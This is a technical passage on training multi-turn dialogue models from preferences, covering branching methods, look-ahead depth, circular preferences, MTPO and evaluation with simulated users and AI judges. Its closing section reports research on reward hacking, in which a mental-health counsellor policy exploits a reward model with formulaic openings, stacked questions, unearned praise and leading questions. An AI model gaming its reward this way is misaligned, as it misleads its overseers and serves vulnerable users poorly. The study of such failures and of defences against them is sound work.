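$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(C^+ \mid B) \;-\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(C^- \mid B).$$

DPO's update has the same direction, and its weight is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of judgements, while BranPO's pairs come from the current policy, and a check of the final answer determines which ending is preferred.

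The steps before the branch point receive the average reward of the endings. Zhao and colleagues prove that this average is unbiased if the software keeps every ending, but BranPO discards some. Suppose a beginning leads to success 90% of the time. If the software tries up to two new endings and stops when it finds a contrast, the average reward is about 0.86. If it keeps trying until it finds one, the average is always 0.5, because it keeps one success and one failure however good the beginning was. Limiting the software to a few attempts keeps this bias modest.

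Sampling more endings generally helped. After the first stage of training, average F1 on three sets of questions was 50.6 with up to two new endings at the last step and 53.1 with up to four. Letting the software go back three steps instead of one raised the 53.1 only to 53.8. Small differences here mean little, though. Zhao and colleagues prove that BranPO without branches is the same as GRPO, yet the two scored 48.5 and 50.7 in this comparison, so the gap of about two points must come from chance or some difference in the set-up.

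For dialogue, the main drawback is that the search works backwards from the end of the conversation. In the trip example, the important decision is the first one, which the search would reach last. Unlike search results, users can also lose patience, so the method would need a user to continue each new ending and a reliable way to tell which one succeeded.

### Choosing the depth and the number of samples

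A look-ahead score can be wrong because it stops too soon or because of luck. Let Δ be the true difference in continuation value between two replies, and $\Delta_h$ the average difference in score when the conversation stops after *h* further turns. If $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of that difference for one pair of continuations, then with *n* independent pairs the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\Delta - \Delta)^2\big] = (\Delta_h - \Delta)^2 + \frac{\sigma_h^2}{n}.$$

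Sampling more continuations reduces only the second term. Looking further ahead usually reduces the first term but increases the variance, and it leaves less money for samples.

Suppose a developer can generate 12 extra turns for each of the two trip replies. After one turn the plan is visible, and the question is ahead by the full 2.3 points, with a variance of 11. Assume each later turn adds 4 to the variance and leaves the average gap unchanged.

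| Window (turns) | Continuations per reply | Average lead of the question | Standard error | Chance that the itinerary scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −2.5 | – | 100% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.3 | 0.96 | about 1% |
| 2 | 6 | 2.3 | 1.58 | 7% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.3 | 2.18 | 15% |
| 6 | 2 | 2.3 | 3.94 | 28% |

Looking ahead one turn is clearly best here, but only because the benefit appears so early. If it appeared in the third turn, 12 one-turn continuations would give a precise score that didn't include the benefit.

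A sensible rule is to look ahead just far enough for the main consequences to appear, then spend the rest of the budget on more continuations. To find that depth, the developer can complete both branches several times at perhaps a hundred branch points, then score each conversation in full and again cut off after one, two or three turns. The right window is the shortest one beyond which the scores stop getting better at predicting which reply wins over full conversations. Testing another window requires no new conversations, only more scoring by the judge.

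For the number of continuations, a useful target is a gap of at least two standard errors, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{4\sigma_h^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With a window of one turn, each trip reply needs nine continuations to give a reliable answer about that one prefix. Two or three per reply may be enough when training on thousands of prefixes.

The published evidence supports some parts of this rule better than others.

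| Choice | Evidence | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Look beyond the reply itself | Every window beat immediate rewards on documents (Wu and colleagues); depth 5 beat depth 0 in all seven rounds (Baruch and colleagues) | Simulated users, with AI judges and text overlap |
| Start with about two turns | Two turns beat one and three (Bo and colleagues) | One user simulator |
| Look to the end if the state is simple | Answers covered less of the request without look-ahead (Zhang, Bao and colleagues) | Cooperative simulated user with known missing facts |
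| Add continuations before depth | Four endings at the last step did nearly as well as searching further back (Zhao and colleagues) | Answer checks for search agents, not dialogue |

None of these depth comparisons involved real users, so a developer should repeat part of the pilot with people before choosing a long window.

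## Training from preferences between whole conversations without a score

REFUEL and the look-ahead methods give each conversation a score. Scores can't represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A developer can instead train the policy on which conversation people prefer, without scoring either one.

### When preferences run in a circle

Suppose 100 people read three finished conversations about the same trip. In A the assistant gives an itinerary at once, in B it asks for dates and a budget first, and in C it offers three short sketches to choose from. Forty people rank them A, B, C, 25 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 35 rank them C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, with 75 people preferring A to B, 65 preferring B to C, and 60 preferring C to A.

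| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Lead that would produce this share | Share predicted by the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 1.10 | 58% |
| B against C | 65% | 0.62 | 48% |
| C against A | 60% | 0.41 | 43% |

No Bradley–Terry scores fit these figures. Whatever the scores are, the three leads have to cancel:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0,$$

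but the leads in the table add up to 2.12. Replacing the logistic function with another formula wouldn't help, because A would still have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

The best-fitting scores are about 0.20 for A, −0.07 for C and −0.13 for B. Training on them would favour A, the itinerary, although 60 of the 100 people prefer C. As *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains, standard RLHF picks the option with the highest Borda score, which is its average share of wins against the others. A has the highest Borda score because it beats B so heavily.

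Social-choice theorists call such a circle a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model can represent a group's preferences only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. Psychologists have long disputed whether individuals have circular preferences, but *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a group can have them even if none of its members do.

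It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had AI judges compare answers from three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's choices formed a circle on 4 to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21 to 23%. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a circle 25% of the time, so most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's circles are probably errors. When Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo every pair in both orders and averaged over all the instructions, they found no circles among 20 models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that newer judges still produce circles on long answers, at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

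Random error doesn't explain all of this. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether a single ranking plus noise could explain models' choices, and rejected that explanation for nearly every combination of model and dataset. In one set of dilemmas about whom to sacrifice, one of OpenAI's open models chose the male athlete over the male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But none of these studies measured whether people's preferences between whole dialogues are circular.

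Many developers still use a score. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset and the reward models trained on it, treats the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation and corrects labels that form circles or gives them less weight. This makes sense when the circles come from careless judging, but in the trip example it would change or discount the labels of people who had made no mistake.

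### A policy that no other policy beats

Without a score, "the best conversation" may not exist, so the developer needs a different aim. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the chance that a conversation held by policy π beats one held by π′ from the same opening request. The usual aim is the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Both players have the same options, so π* wins at least half the time against any opponent.

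In the trip example, π* produces A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%. Against an assistant that always produces A, it wins

$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5,$$

and the same calculation gives 0.5 against B and against C. The assistant trained on Bradley–Terry scores, which always produces A, would lose 60% of the time to one that always produces C.

If one conversation beats each of the others, the equilibrium is to produce that one. Otherwise the policy has to choose at random among several, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes before proposing a sequential game as an alternative. Mixing protects the assistant against every rival, but the 40 people who like A best would get it less than a third of the time. An assistant that could find out which kind of traveller it was talking to would do better by giving each their first choice.

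Training a policy to win comparisons can also lower its average score. The risky reply described earlier beats the safe one in 53% of comparisons but scores lower on average, so a Nash policy choosing between the two would always choose the risky one. A developer who has a meaningful score therefore loses useful information by ignoring it.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the idea to 2015 research on choosing between options from pairwise comparisons, where the equilibrium is called a von Neumann winner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits a 2023 paper with first seeking a policy that is a von Neumann winner over whole sequences of actions.

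### How MTPO works

Lang and colleagues, who used the example of the car dealer's high opening price, developed Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) to find such a policy for conversations. (Other researchers cite this work as Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, after the first two names on its full author list.) Before training starts, the developer fits a preference model to labelled pairs of finished conversations. It reads both conversations together and estimates the chance that the judge prefers the first, so it can represent a circle. Each round then has four steps:

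1. The current policy holds two separate conversations from the same opening request.
2. The preference model estimates how likely each is to beat the other.
3. A critic learns to predict from any prefix how well the conversation will do.
4. Training makes a reply more likely if the conversation then did better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it did worse. A penalty keeps the policy near the reference model.

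The updated policy supplies both conversations in the next round, so it always competes against itself.

The critic's predictions rest on a new kind of continuation value. For a prefix *s* and a reply *y*,

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s,y) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(h \succ \pi') - \beta \sum_{k} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})[s_k] \;\Big|\; s, y\Big],$$

where *h* is the finished conversation when π carries on after *y*, and the sum runs over the assistant's remaining turns, counting the current one. The unusual part is the opponent. Although π continues from *s*, π′ starts a fresh conversation from the opening request. A reply in the sixth turn therefore gets credit for beating conversations that may never have reached anything like *s*.

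In the original trip example, suppose we ignore the penalty and the policy sends the itinerary and the question equally often. Then Q, the probability that a conversation with a given opening beats a fresh one, is 61% for the question and 39% for the itinerary.

The ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)^{\beta\eta_t}\; \pi_t(y \mid s)^{1-\beta\eta_t}\; e^{\eta_t Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s,y)}.$$

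The first two factors keep the new policy between the reference and the current policy, and the third gives more weight to replies that win. With β at zero, this is REFUEL's ideal update with the score replaced by a chance of winning. With η at 1, one round raises the share of questions from 50% to 55%, and ten rounds raise it to 89%.

Lang and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the unique equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. If *H* is the number of assistant turns and $\bar Q$ a bound on the size of the Q values, then after *t* rounds

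$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) \le \frac{32\,H\,\bar Q^2}{\beta^2 (t+1)}.$$

Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. The guarantee covers the latest policy, so the developer doesn't have to average over all the earlier ones. But the constant is so large that with ten turns, $\bar Q = 1$ and β = 0.01, one of the values Lang and colleagues tried, the bound takes 3.2 million rounds to fall to 1. Their training runs lasted 50,000 steps. The proof also assumes exact values of Q at every prefix, while the version they trained estimates them with a network and leaves out the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. The theorem shows that the method has the right target, but gives little idea of how close a real training run gets to it.

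### Are comparisons between siblings too local?

MTPO never goes back to a prefix to try a second reply. Lang and colleagues object that comparing two branches from the same prefix evaluates only a local choice. If the assistant has already sent a bad itinerary, comparing two continuations shows which recovers better, but not that both are worse than a conversation in which the assistant asked a question first.

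Under a single score, this information is unnecessary at that prefix. A result in their own appendix shows why. Let *J* be a policy's average final score. Leaving out the penalty,

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}\Big[\sum_t \sum_y \big(\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s_t)\big)\, Q^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s_t, y)\Big].$$

Adding the same constant to Q for every reply at a prefix doesn't change the sum, because both policies' probabilities sum to 1, so only differences in Q between sibling replies matter. If the new policy moves probability towards the better replies at every prefix, no term in the sum is negative and the policy can't get worse. The developer learns that the itinerary was a bad opening by comparing branches at the first turn, where sibling branches are fresh conversations.

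The objection is right when preferences are circular. In the example of the 100 readers, suppose that B and C share their first reply and split at the second turn, and that the current policy produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. A sibling comparison at the second turn favours B, because 65% of readers prefer it to C. But B wins only 31.5% of the time against a fresh conversation from this policy, because that conversation is usually A, which most readers prefer to B. C wins 56.5% of the time. MTPO would therefore make C more likely, while a developer who compared only siblings would favour B.

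Branching itself doesn't cause this, since the developer could still complete both branches and compare each with the same set of fresh conversations. The difference between the branches' win rates would then estimate the difference in MTPO's Q, but this would require more conversations and more judgements.

### A teacher and a student

Lang and colleagues tested MTPO mainly on Education Dialogue, a task they created in which a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis to a student. The teacher doesn't know at the start whether the student prefers discussion, lectures, practical activities or stories, and the student may become rude or anxious if the lesson takes another form. Lang and colleagues fine-tuned two small T5 language models on example lessons that Gemini wrote, one to play the teacher and the other to play the student.

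Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences. Its instructions described a good lesson as one with clear, enthusiastic teaching in which the student feels free to ask questions. Lang and colleagues used no human ratings, and they say they aimed to match Gemini's preferences rather than people's.

The MTPO experiments compared three kinds of training data. For reply-level labels, Gemini predicted which of two teacher replies to the same prefix would lead to the better lesson. For completed-branch labels, the software continued both branches to the end, and Gemini compared the finished lessons. Standard RLHF and Nash-MD, a single-turn method with the same aim as MTPO, used both sets of labels. The third kind of data consisted of comparisons between whole lessons on the same topic. MTPO used these comparisons, as did a multi-turn version of RLHF in which a Bradley–Terry reward model scores the finished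 lesson. MTPO-τ is a variant of MTPO whose opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained teacher won, averaged over three training runs of each method. Flan-T5 XL, a smaller model, judged 1,600 conversations per comparison.

| Training | Against the starting model | Against RLHF with reply-level labels |
|---|---|---|
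| RLHF, reply-level labels | 83.6 | – |
| RLHF, completed-branch labels | 80.3 | 48.5 |
| Nash-MD, reply-level labels | 65.3 | 37.2 |
| Nash-MD, completed-branch labels | 67.6 | 34.6 |
| RLHF, whole conversations | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| MTPO | 90.9 | 60.8 |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7 | 64.6 |

The methods that learned from whole conversations beat all four that learned from single turns. Multi-turn RLHF did worse than reply-level RLHF against the starting model but won 60% of their direct comparisons. Bradley–Terry scores based on the results against the starting model would predict a 42% win rate. One score may not capture the judge's preferences, although the direct result had a standard deviation of 6 points across training runs.

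Gemini Ultra then judged the main candidates and found larger gaps between them. MTPO-τ beat multi-turn RLHF 71% of the time when the models had 770 million parameters and 86% when they had three billion. Multi-turn RLHF beat reply-level RLHF 55% and 82% of the time, respectively. Since Gemini had also supplied the training labels, these results show how well each method learned Gemini's preferences, and a different judge might find smaller differences between the lessons.

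Lang and colleagues say they expected MTPO to beat multi-turn RLHF because no reward defines a good lesson. That suggests circular preferences (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) were the reason, but their data offer little support for this. The eight models in the first test, including the starting model, can be ranked so that each beats every model below it. Preferences between individual lessons could still be circular, but nobody reports checking for this.

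Their second task, Car Dealer, gives a stronger reason for doubt. A dealer tries to sell a car for as much as possible, and the reward depends on the sale price. The preferences come from applying the Bradley–Terry model to that reward, so they can't be cyclic. Each result below averages five training runs, with a 95% margin of at most 0.3.

| What training used | Method | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
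| The true reward | Standard reinforcement learning | 58.4 |
| True preferences | MTPO | 57.1 |
| A reward model fitted to preferences | RLHF | 53.2 |
| A preference model fitted to preferences | MTPO | 58.6 |

MTPO came close to standard reinforcement learning with less information, and beat RLHF by 5.4. The Bradley–Terry assumption held exactly here, so a violation of it can't explain MTPO's advantage over RLHF. Lang and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model, perhaps because it depends less on which policy produced the data. The same could explain much of the gap in Education Dialogue. Strangely, MTPO also did better with a fitted preference model than with the true preferences, so the set-up probably matters more than the narrow margins imply.

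### Why completed branches didn't help

The most important result for branching is in the first table, where standard RLHF trained on completed-branch labels won 48.5% of the time against standard RLHF trained on reply-level labels. The standard deviation was 1.6 points, so neither is clearly ahead. With Nash-MD, completed branches won 49%. Finishing every branch before judging it took far more computing and brought no measurable benefit.

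Lang and colleagues' explanation is that such labels become outdated. A completed branch shows where a reply led when the old policy continued the conversation, but training then changes that policy. If the teacher originally asked students how they liked to learn and then lectured them anyway, the labels would count against asking, even after the teacher had learned to use the answer. Generating new on-policy branches in every round, as REFUEL does, would avoid this.

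Staleness is a plausible explanation, but it can't be the only one. Labels are freshest at the start of training, so completed branches should at least help early on, but Lang and colleagues don't report results over time. They also didn't collect new labels during training, which would have tested the explanation directly. Multi-turn RLHF also used a fixed reward model, but that model scored finished lessons, so the value of asking a question could rise as the teacher improved. Its better results are consistent with both the staleness explanation and the advice to score whole conversations before averaging.

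The reply-level labels were also unusually hard to beat, because Gemini was instructed to forecast the whole lesson and so already took later turns into account. Both the teacher and the student had been trained on lessons that Gemini wrote, which may have made Gemini very good at predicting what would happen next. Human raters who can't predict what the assistant will do might gain more from seeing the rest of the conversation. Labels from completed branches also depend partly on luck in the later turns, which a forecast leaves out. Gemini Ultra didn't judge the completed-branch models in the final test, so the result relies on the smaller judge.

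Branch labels have given poor results elsewhere too. *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025) compared ways of training an assistant that recommends products, using 500 simulated tasks. Two methods that took turn-level labels from simulated trees needed 2,500 conversations and made the assistant worse, which the paper attributes to noise in the trees. Methods that learned from whole conversations needed 1,000 and helped a little. The paper's own method needed 500 and did best, but the comparison may be biased in its favor.

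Branching may still be useful, but the two studies show that a developer shouldn't assume the benefit of completed branches will justify the effort of producing them. The developer should first train a small model on reply-level forecasts from the same prefixes.

### Later work on preferences without a score

Most newer research on general preferences still deals with single replies. For example, *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the single opponent with a population of opponents and reports better results than two-player methods on instruction-following tests.

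Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, model conversation as a game in which a judge compares two conversations after every turn. A policy's payoff is the sum of its chances of winning each comparison. They argue that this shows more precisely which turns went well. But it brings back the problem with adding up rewards, since a clarifying question may lose the first comparison before its benefit appears in later turns. Their better method, OMPO, gets within ε of the equilibrium in a number of updates proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for earlier methods.

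In practice, OMPO replaces the fresh conversations with siblings. The policy writes five replies to one prefix, and a small preference model called PairRM compares them. This shortcut can go wrong when preferences are circular. After three rounds, OMPO raised a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model's score on MT-Bench-101, a test of multi-turn dialogue, from 6.22 to 6.78 out of 10. The best round of DPO reached 6.36, and the best round of SPPO, a single-turn method for general preferences, reached 6.58. GPT-4o mini assigned all the scores.

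Wu, Viano and colleagues also tested following each branch to its end and estimating Q from the whole remaining conversation. This gave a slight advantage in the first two rounds but none by the third. Stale labels could produce the same pattern, but here the labels were fresh each round. A simpler explanation is that tests of this family of methods mostly use fixed user messages, so a good reply has little chance to change what the user does next.

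Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, avoid scores for a more practical reason. They train agents that use search tools to plan trips or write research reports. They observe that as an agent improves, an AI judge gives all its attempts nearly the same score. On a scale from 0 to 1, most scores might fall between 0.8 and 0.9, where the judge's noise is as large as the real differences between attempts. ArenaRL instead samples a group of attempts at one request, has a judge compare them in pairs, and trains the agent on their ranks.

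Comparing every pair of attempts in a group of eight takes 28 matches. A knockout tournament, with each attempt seeded by a first match against a standard attempt, takes 14 and worked almost as well. On travel planning, the agent trained with all 28 matches won 32.9% of comparisons with a strong baseline, and the agent trained with the tournament won 32.5%. In the main experiment, ArenaRL won 41.8%, while GRPO with separate scores won 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. Some of that gap may come from the judges' inputs, which included the agent's reasoning and searches as well as its answer for ArenaRL, but only the answer for GRPO. *ArenaFlow* (2026) goes further by dividing the credit for an attempt's rank among its steps.

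These agents answer one request without any replies from a user, so the results provide little evidence about dialogue. Ranking also reintroduces the assumption that the attempts have a single order. If the three trip conversations were ranked by a knockout tournament that compared A with B first, A would win and then lose to C, making C the overall winner. If B and C were compared first, B would win and then lose to A, making A the overall winner. The policy would learn to prefer sketches or itineraries depending on which pair was compared first.

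## Testing the trained model and finding failures

Whichever method the developer uses, a rising score during training doesn't show that conversations have improved, because training pushes the policy towards anything that raises the score. The test needs new conversations, with users and judges that had no influence on training. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Collect several hundred opening requests that training never used, including some that already contain everything the assistant needs.
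2. From each opening, let the new model and a comparison model hold separate conversations to the end, with the same simulated user pursuing the same goal.
3. Repeat this with simulated users that played no part in training.
4. Have judges that played no part in training compare the finished conversations, with each pair shown in both orders.
5. Calculate the win rate overall, at each turn, and after allowing for length.
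6. Let real people talk to both models, and check whether the result holds.

Test conversations should start from the beginning because a stored prefix contains another model's replies. If the prefix already includes an itinerary, the test can't show whether the new model would have asked for dates first. If the trained model beats the untrained one, that shows only that some kind of training helped. To find out whether completed branches helped, the developer also needs to compare it with a model trained for equally long on reply-level comparisons from the same prefixes.

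Swapping the order, as Li and colleagues did, cancels a judge's preference for whichever conversation comes first. Length needs a separate correction. One way is to fit

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{new wins})}{P(\text{old wins})} = a + b\,\ln\frac{L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{old}}},$$

where *L* is the number of words the assistant wrote. The win rate at equal length is then σ(*a*). Suppose the new model writes 30% more and wins 58% of the time. If the fit gives *b* = 0.9, then *a* is about 0.09, and the win rate at equal length is only 52%.

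The developer should report both figures, because extra length can be useful. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, found that the longer of two chats between strangers was more successful 61% of the time. But in calls about flight bookings, raters thought the agent did the task better in the shorter call 65% of the time.

### How big a gain has to be

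With *n* independent comparisons and a true win rate *p*, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 500 conversations and a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 4.4 points either way. If the new model wins 53% of them, the interval runs from 48.6% to 57.4%, and a model no better than the old one would do at least this well about one time in ten. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,070 comparisons, and having an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain takes about 2,200.

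A 3-point gap between two separate tests is even weaker evidence. If one model beats a common baseline in 57% of 500 comparisons and another beats it in 54% of 500, the margin of error for the difference is about 6 points. Comparing the two models directly is more efficient. Ties narrow the margin slightly when each counts as half a win. If a fifth of 500 comparisons are ties, the margin falls from 4.4 points to 3.9.

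The formula applies only to independent choices, and we can't assume that several choices by one person are independent. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) had at least 90 people compare each pair of assistants over at least five turns, which gives at least 450 choices per pair. With 450 independent choices, the margin of error would be 4.6 percentage points. If each person always preferred the same assistant, it would be 10.3 points, the same as for 90 independent choices. They therefore estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole conversations.

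Testing each turn separately makes a false alarm more likely. With five independent tests at the 95% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%, so the developer should decide beforehand which turns matter most. None of these margins covers random variation between training runs, which the developer can measure only by repeating the training.

### Simulated users that are too easy

A policy can learn to suit the quirks of the simulated user it trained with. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of a three-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users and keeping everything else the same. One user was a language model instructed to play a person, which is the usual method. Another was the same model fine-tuned on people's messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. The table gives average scores out of 100.

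| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another fine-tuned user, unused in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-playing user. But in a writing study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 57.3% of direct comparisons with the other. It also beat the original assistant 58.1% of the time, while the one trained with the role-playing user did so 50.6% of the time, which was not a detectable improvement.

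Testing with a new simulated user revealed only part of the problem. The assistant trained with the role-playing user still gained 12 points when tested with the fine-tuned simulated users, although people noticed no gain. The same AI judges supplied both the training rewards and the scores in the table, so the assistant may also have learned to suit those judges.

Participants in the human study chose between two replies at each turn and continued from the one they preferred, so the study compared replies rather than whole conversations. A study of whole conversations should give each person one assistant from start to finish, as CollabLLM's user study did. In that study, training with a role-playing user did help.

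Simulated users often make the assistant's job easier by writing too much. *AutoSim*, a 2026 work on conversational search, reports that its default simulated user wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

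Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report success rates of 82 to 84% with three newer simulated users, compared with 63.6% for people. Zhou and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with an older assistant. If Phan, Huynh and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from the better assistant.

Simulation can underestimate the assistant's success rate as well as overestimate it. Seshadri and colleagues chose some tasks that the assistant had failed in all five simulated runs. With people in the United States, it succeeded on 30.8% of them. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Chance in the five runs probably explains part of these differences, but a developer who relied on the simulation would misjudge which requests need work.

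Prompting the simulator to behave more like a person has had limited success. The prompts tried in *AutoSim* changed the messages' length and other statistics, but a classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones. A prompt based on Zhou and colleagues' findings made some behaviour more realistic but lowered the score on their overall index of similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6.

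Training on human messages looks more promising, though the evidence conflicts. Phan and colleagues trained a simulator on real conversations and on 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through. Agents that practised with it did better with all nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents that practised with GPT-5.5. But Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised simulators and found that they resembled people less than the best general models did, perhaps because the simulators were bad at following the role-play instructions.

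Even an unrealistic simulated user may rank assistants in roughly the right order. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked on mathematics problems or documents with nine models, then repeated them with simulated users. The assistants' ratings in the two settings correlated at 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. Giving the simulator a profile of the person it replaced raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. However, the profiles came from the same conversations the simulator was meant to reproduce, so a developer without such records should expect lower correlations.

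Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks in each domain. A company can afford the human part. Dou and colleagues spent around $10,000 on 909 conversations, so at that rate 500 conversations with each of two models would cost about $11,000. The sample should again include the groups the assistant will serve, because success rates differ between them. Seshadri and colleagues' assistant succeeded on 52.1% of tasks with Americans aged 55 and over who spoke Standard American English, but only 33.4% with those who spoke African American Vernacular English.

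### How well AI judges assess whole conversations

People disagree about conversations, so it helps to compare how often an AI judge agrees with people against how often people agree with one another. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), people compared 175 pairs of hotel and restaurant conversations with simulated customers. Excluding ties, they agreed with the AI judges 76.3% of the time and with one another 65.1% of the time. When the two AI judges agreed with each other, people agreed with them 83.2% of the time. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports that, on dementia-care dialogues, an AI judge matched the majority of three raters in 81.3% of 400 comparisons.

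Züfle and colleagues got much worse results from the flight-booking calls. People agreed with one another 84% of the time about which agent had done the task better, but the AI judges agreed with them only 38 to 65% of the time. None did better than always picking the shorter call. In the chats between strangers, two of the judges chose whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. All the judges were open models with at most about 30 billion parameters, so stronger judges may do better. The six older models that Chen and colleagues tested on conversations with images also barely beat chance.

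Judges seem to find some qualities harder to assess than others. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of assistants that use software tools, reports a kappa of 0.68 for task success and 0.53 for dialogue quality. For coding assistants, *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) reports 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. Assessing coherence requires judging the whole conversation, as does comparing branches. The judge still ranked two systems' coherence correctly 84.3% of the time when people clearly preferred one, because errors about single conversations partly cancel.

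Errors that affect both models equally still make a gain harder to detect. Suppose people would prefer the new model 60% of the time, and the judge agrees with them 76% of the time, whichever model they prefer. The judge's win rate will then be

$$0.6 \times 0.76 + 0.4 \times 0.24 = 55.2\%.$$

The lead over 50% shrinks by about half, so detecting it takes nearly four times as many conversations.

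Bias towards one model is worse, since more conversations don't reduce it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models judge medical conversations of two to eight turns. At every length, the models as a group ranked their own conversations higher than outside judges did, so a developer should avoid judges from the same family as either model being compared. Longer replies also generally got better ratings.

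A judge may also become more lenient as a conversation goes on, which would favour a model whose conversations run longer. In a small pilot, *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) found that an AI judge rated empathy 0.18 points higher than people did in early turns and 0.50 points higher in late turns, on a five-point scale. The people could see the judge's scores, which may have pulled their own scores closer to the judge's.

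### When the policy games the reward

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a mental-health counsellor, using a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' annotations. At every step of the single-turn runs, the policy wrote 16 replies to each of 32 stored conversations, and training favoured replies that scored above the average for their conversation. As an independent check, the researchers used MindEval, in which the counsellor talks to simulated patients for ten turns and an AI judge rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

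Over 200 steps the reward model's scores kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Researchers call this reward hacking: the policy finds features that the reward model overvalues and produces more of them. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Other replies stacked several questions together, repeated the patient's words at length, or explained the science behind a simple exercise. Any of these might be fine once, but the policy used them in conversation after conversation. (When Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".)

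Their remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores, looking for bad habits among the replies that training favours. It can add one penalty at a time, such as one for asking two or more distinct questions in a single reply. A judge checks every new reply against the current list, and the reward becomes

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\,n_t(x,y),$$

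where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n_t$ the number of penalties the reply triggers. The software drops a penalty once no sampled reply triggers it.

With Dynalize, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. Late in training, however, the reward model gave this better policy a lower average score, 0.92 against 1.00. By the end, replies from the policy trained without penalties showed more than four of the listed habits on average, compared with fewer than two for the Dynalize policy.

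In the multi-turn run, the policy wrote up to four replies in each conversation, with a language model playing the patient. The reward was the average of the reward model's scores for those replies, and each habit counted once per conversation. Baldo and colleagues thought the reward model might now detect repetition, because its input included the policy's earlier replies. But without penalties, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Stacked questions reappeared, along with unearned praise and either-or questions that pushed patients towards the counsellor's own interpretation. Penalties again kept the MindEval scores high.

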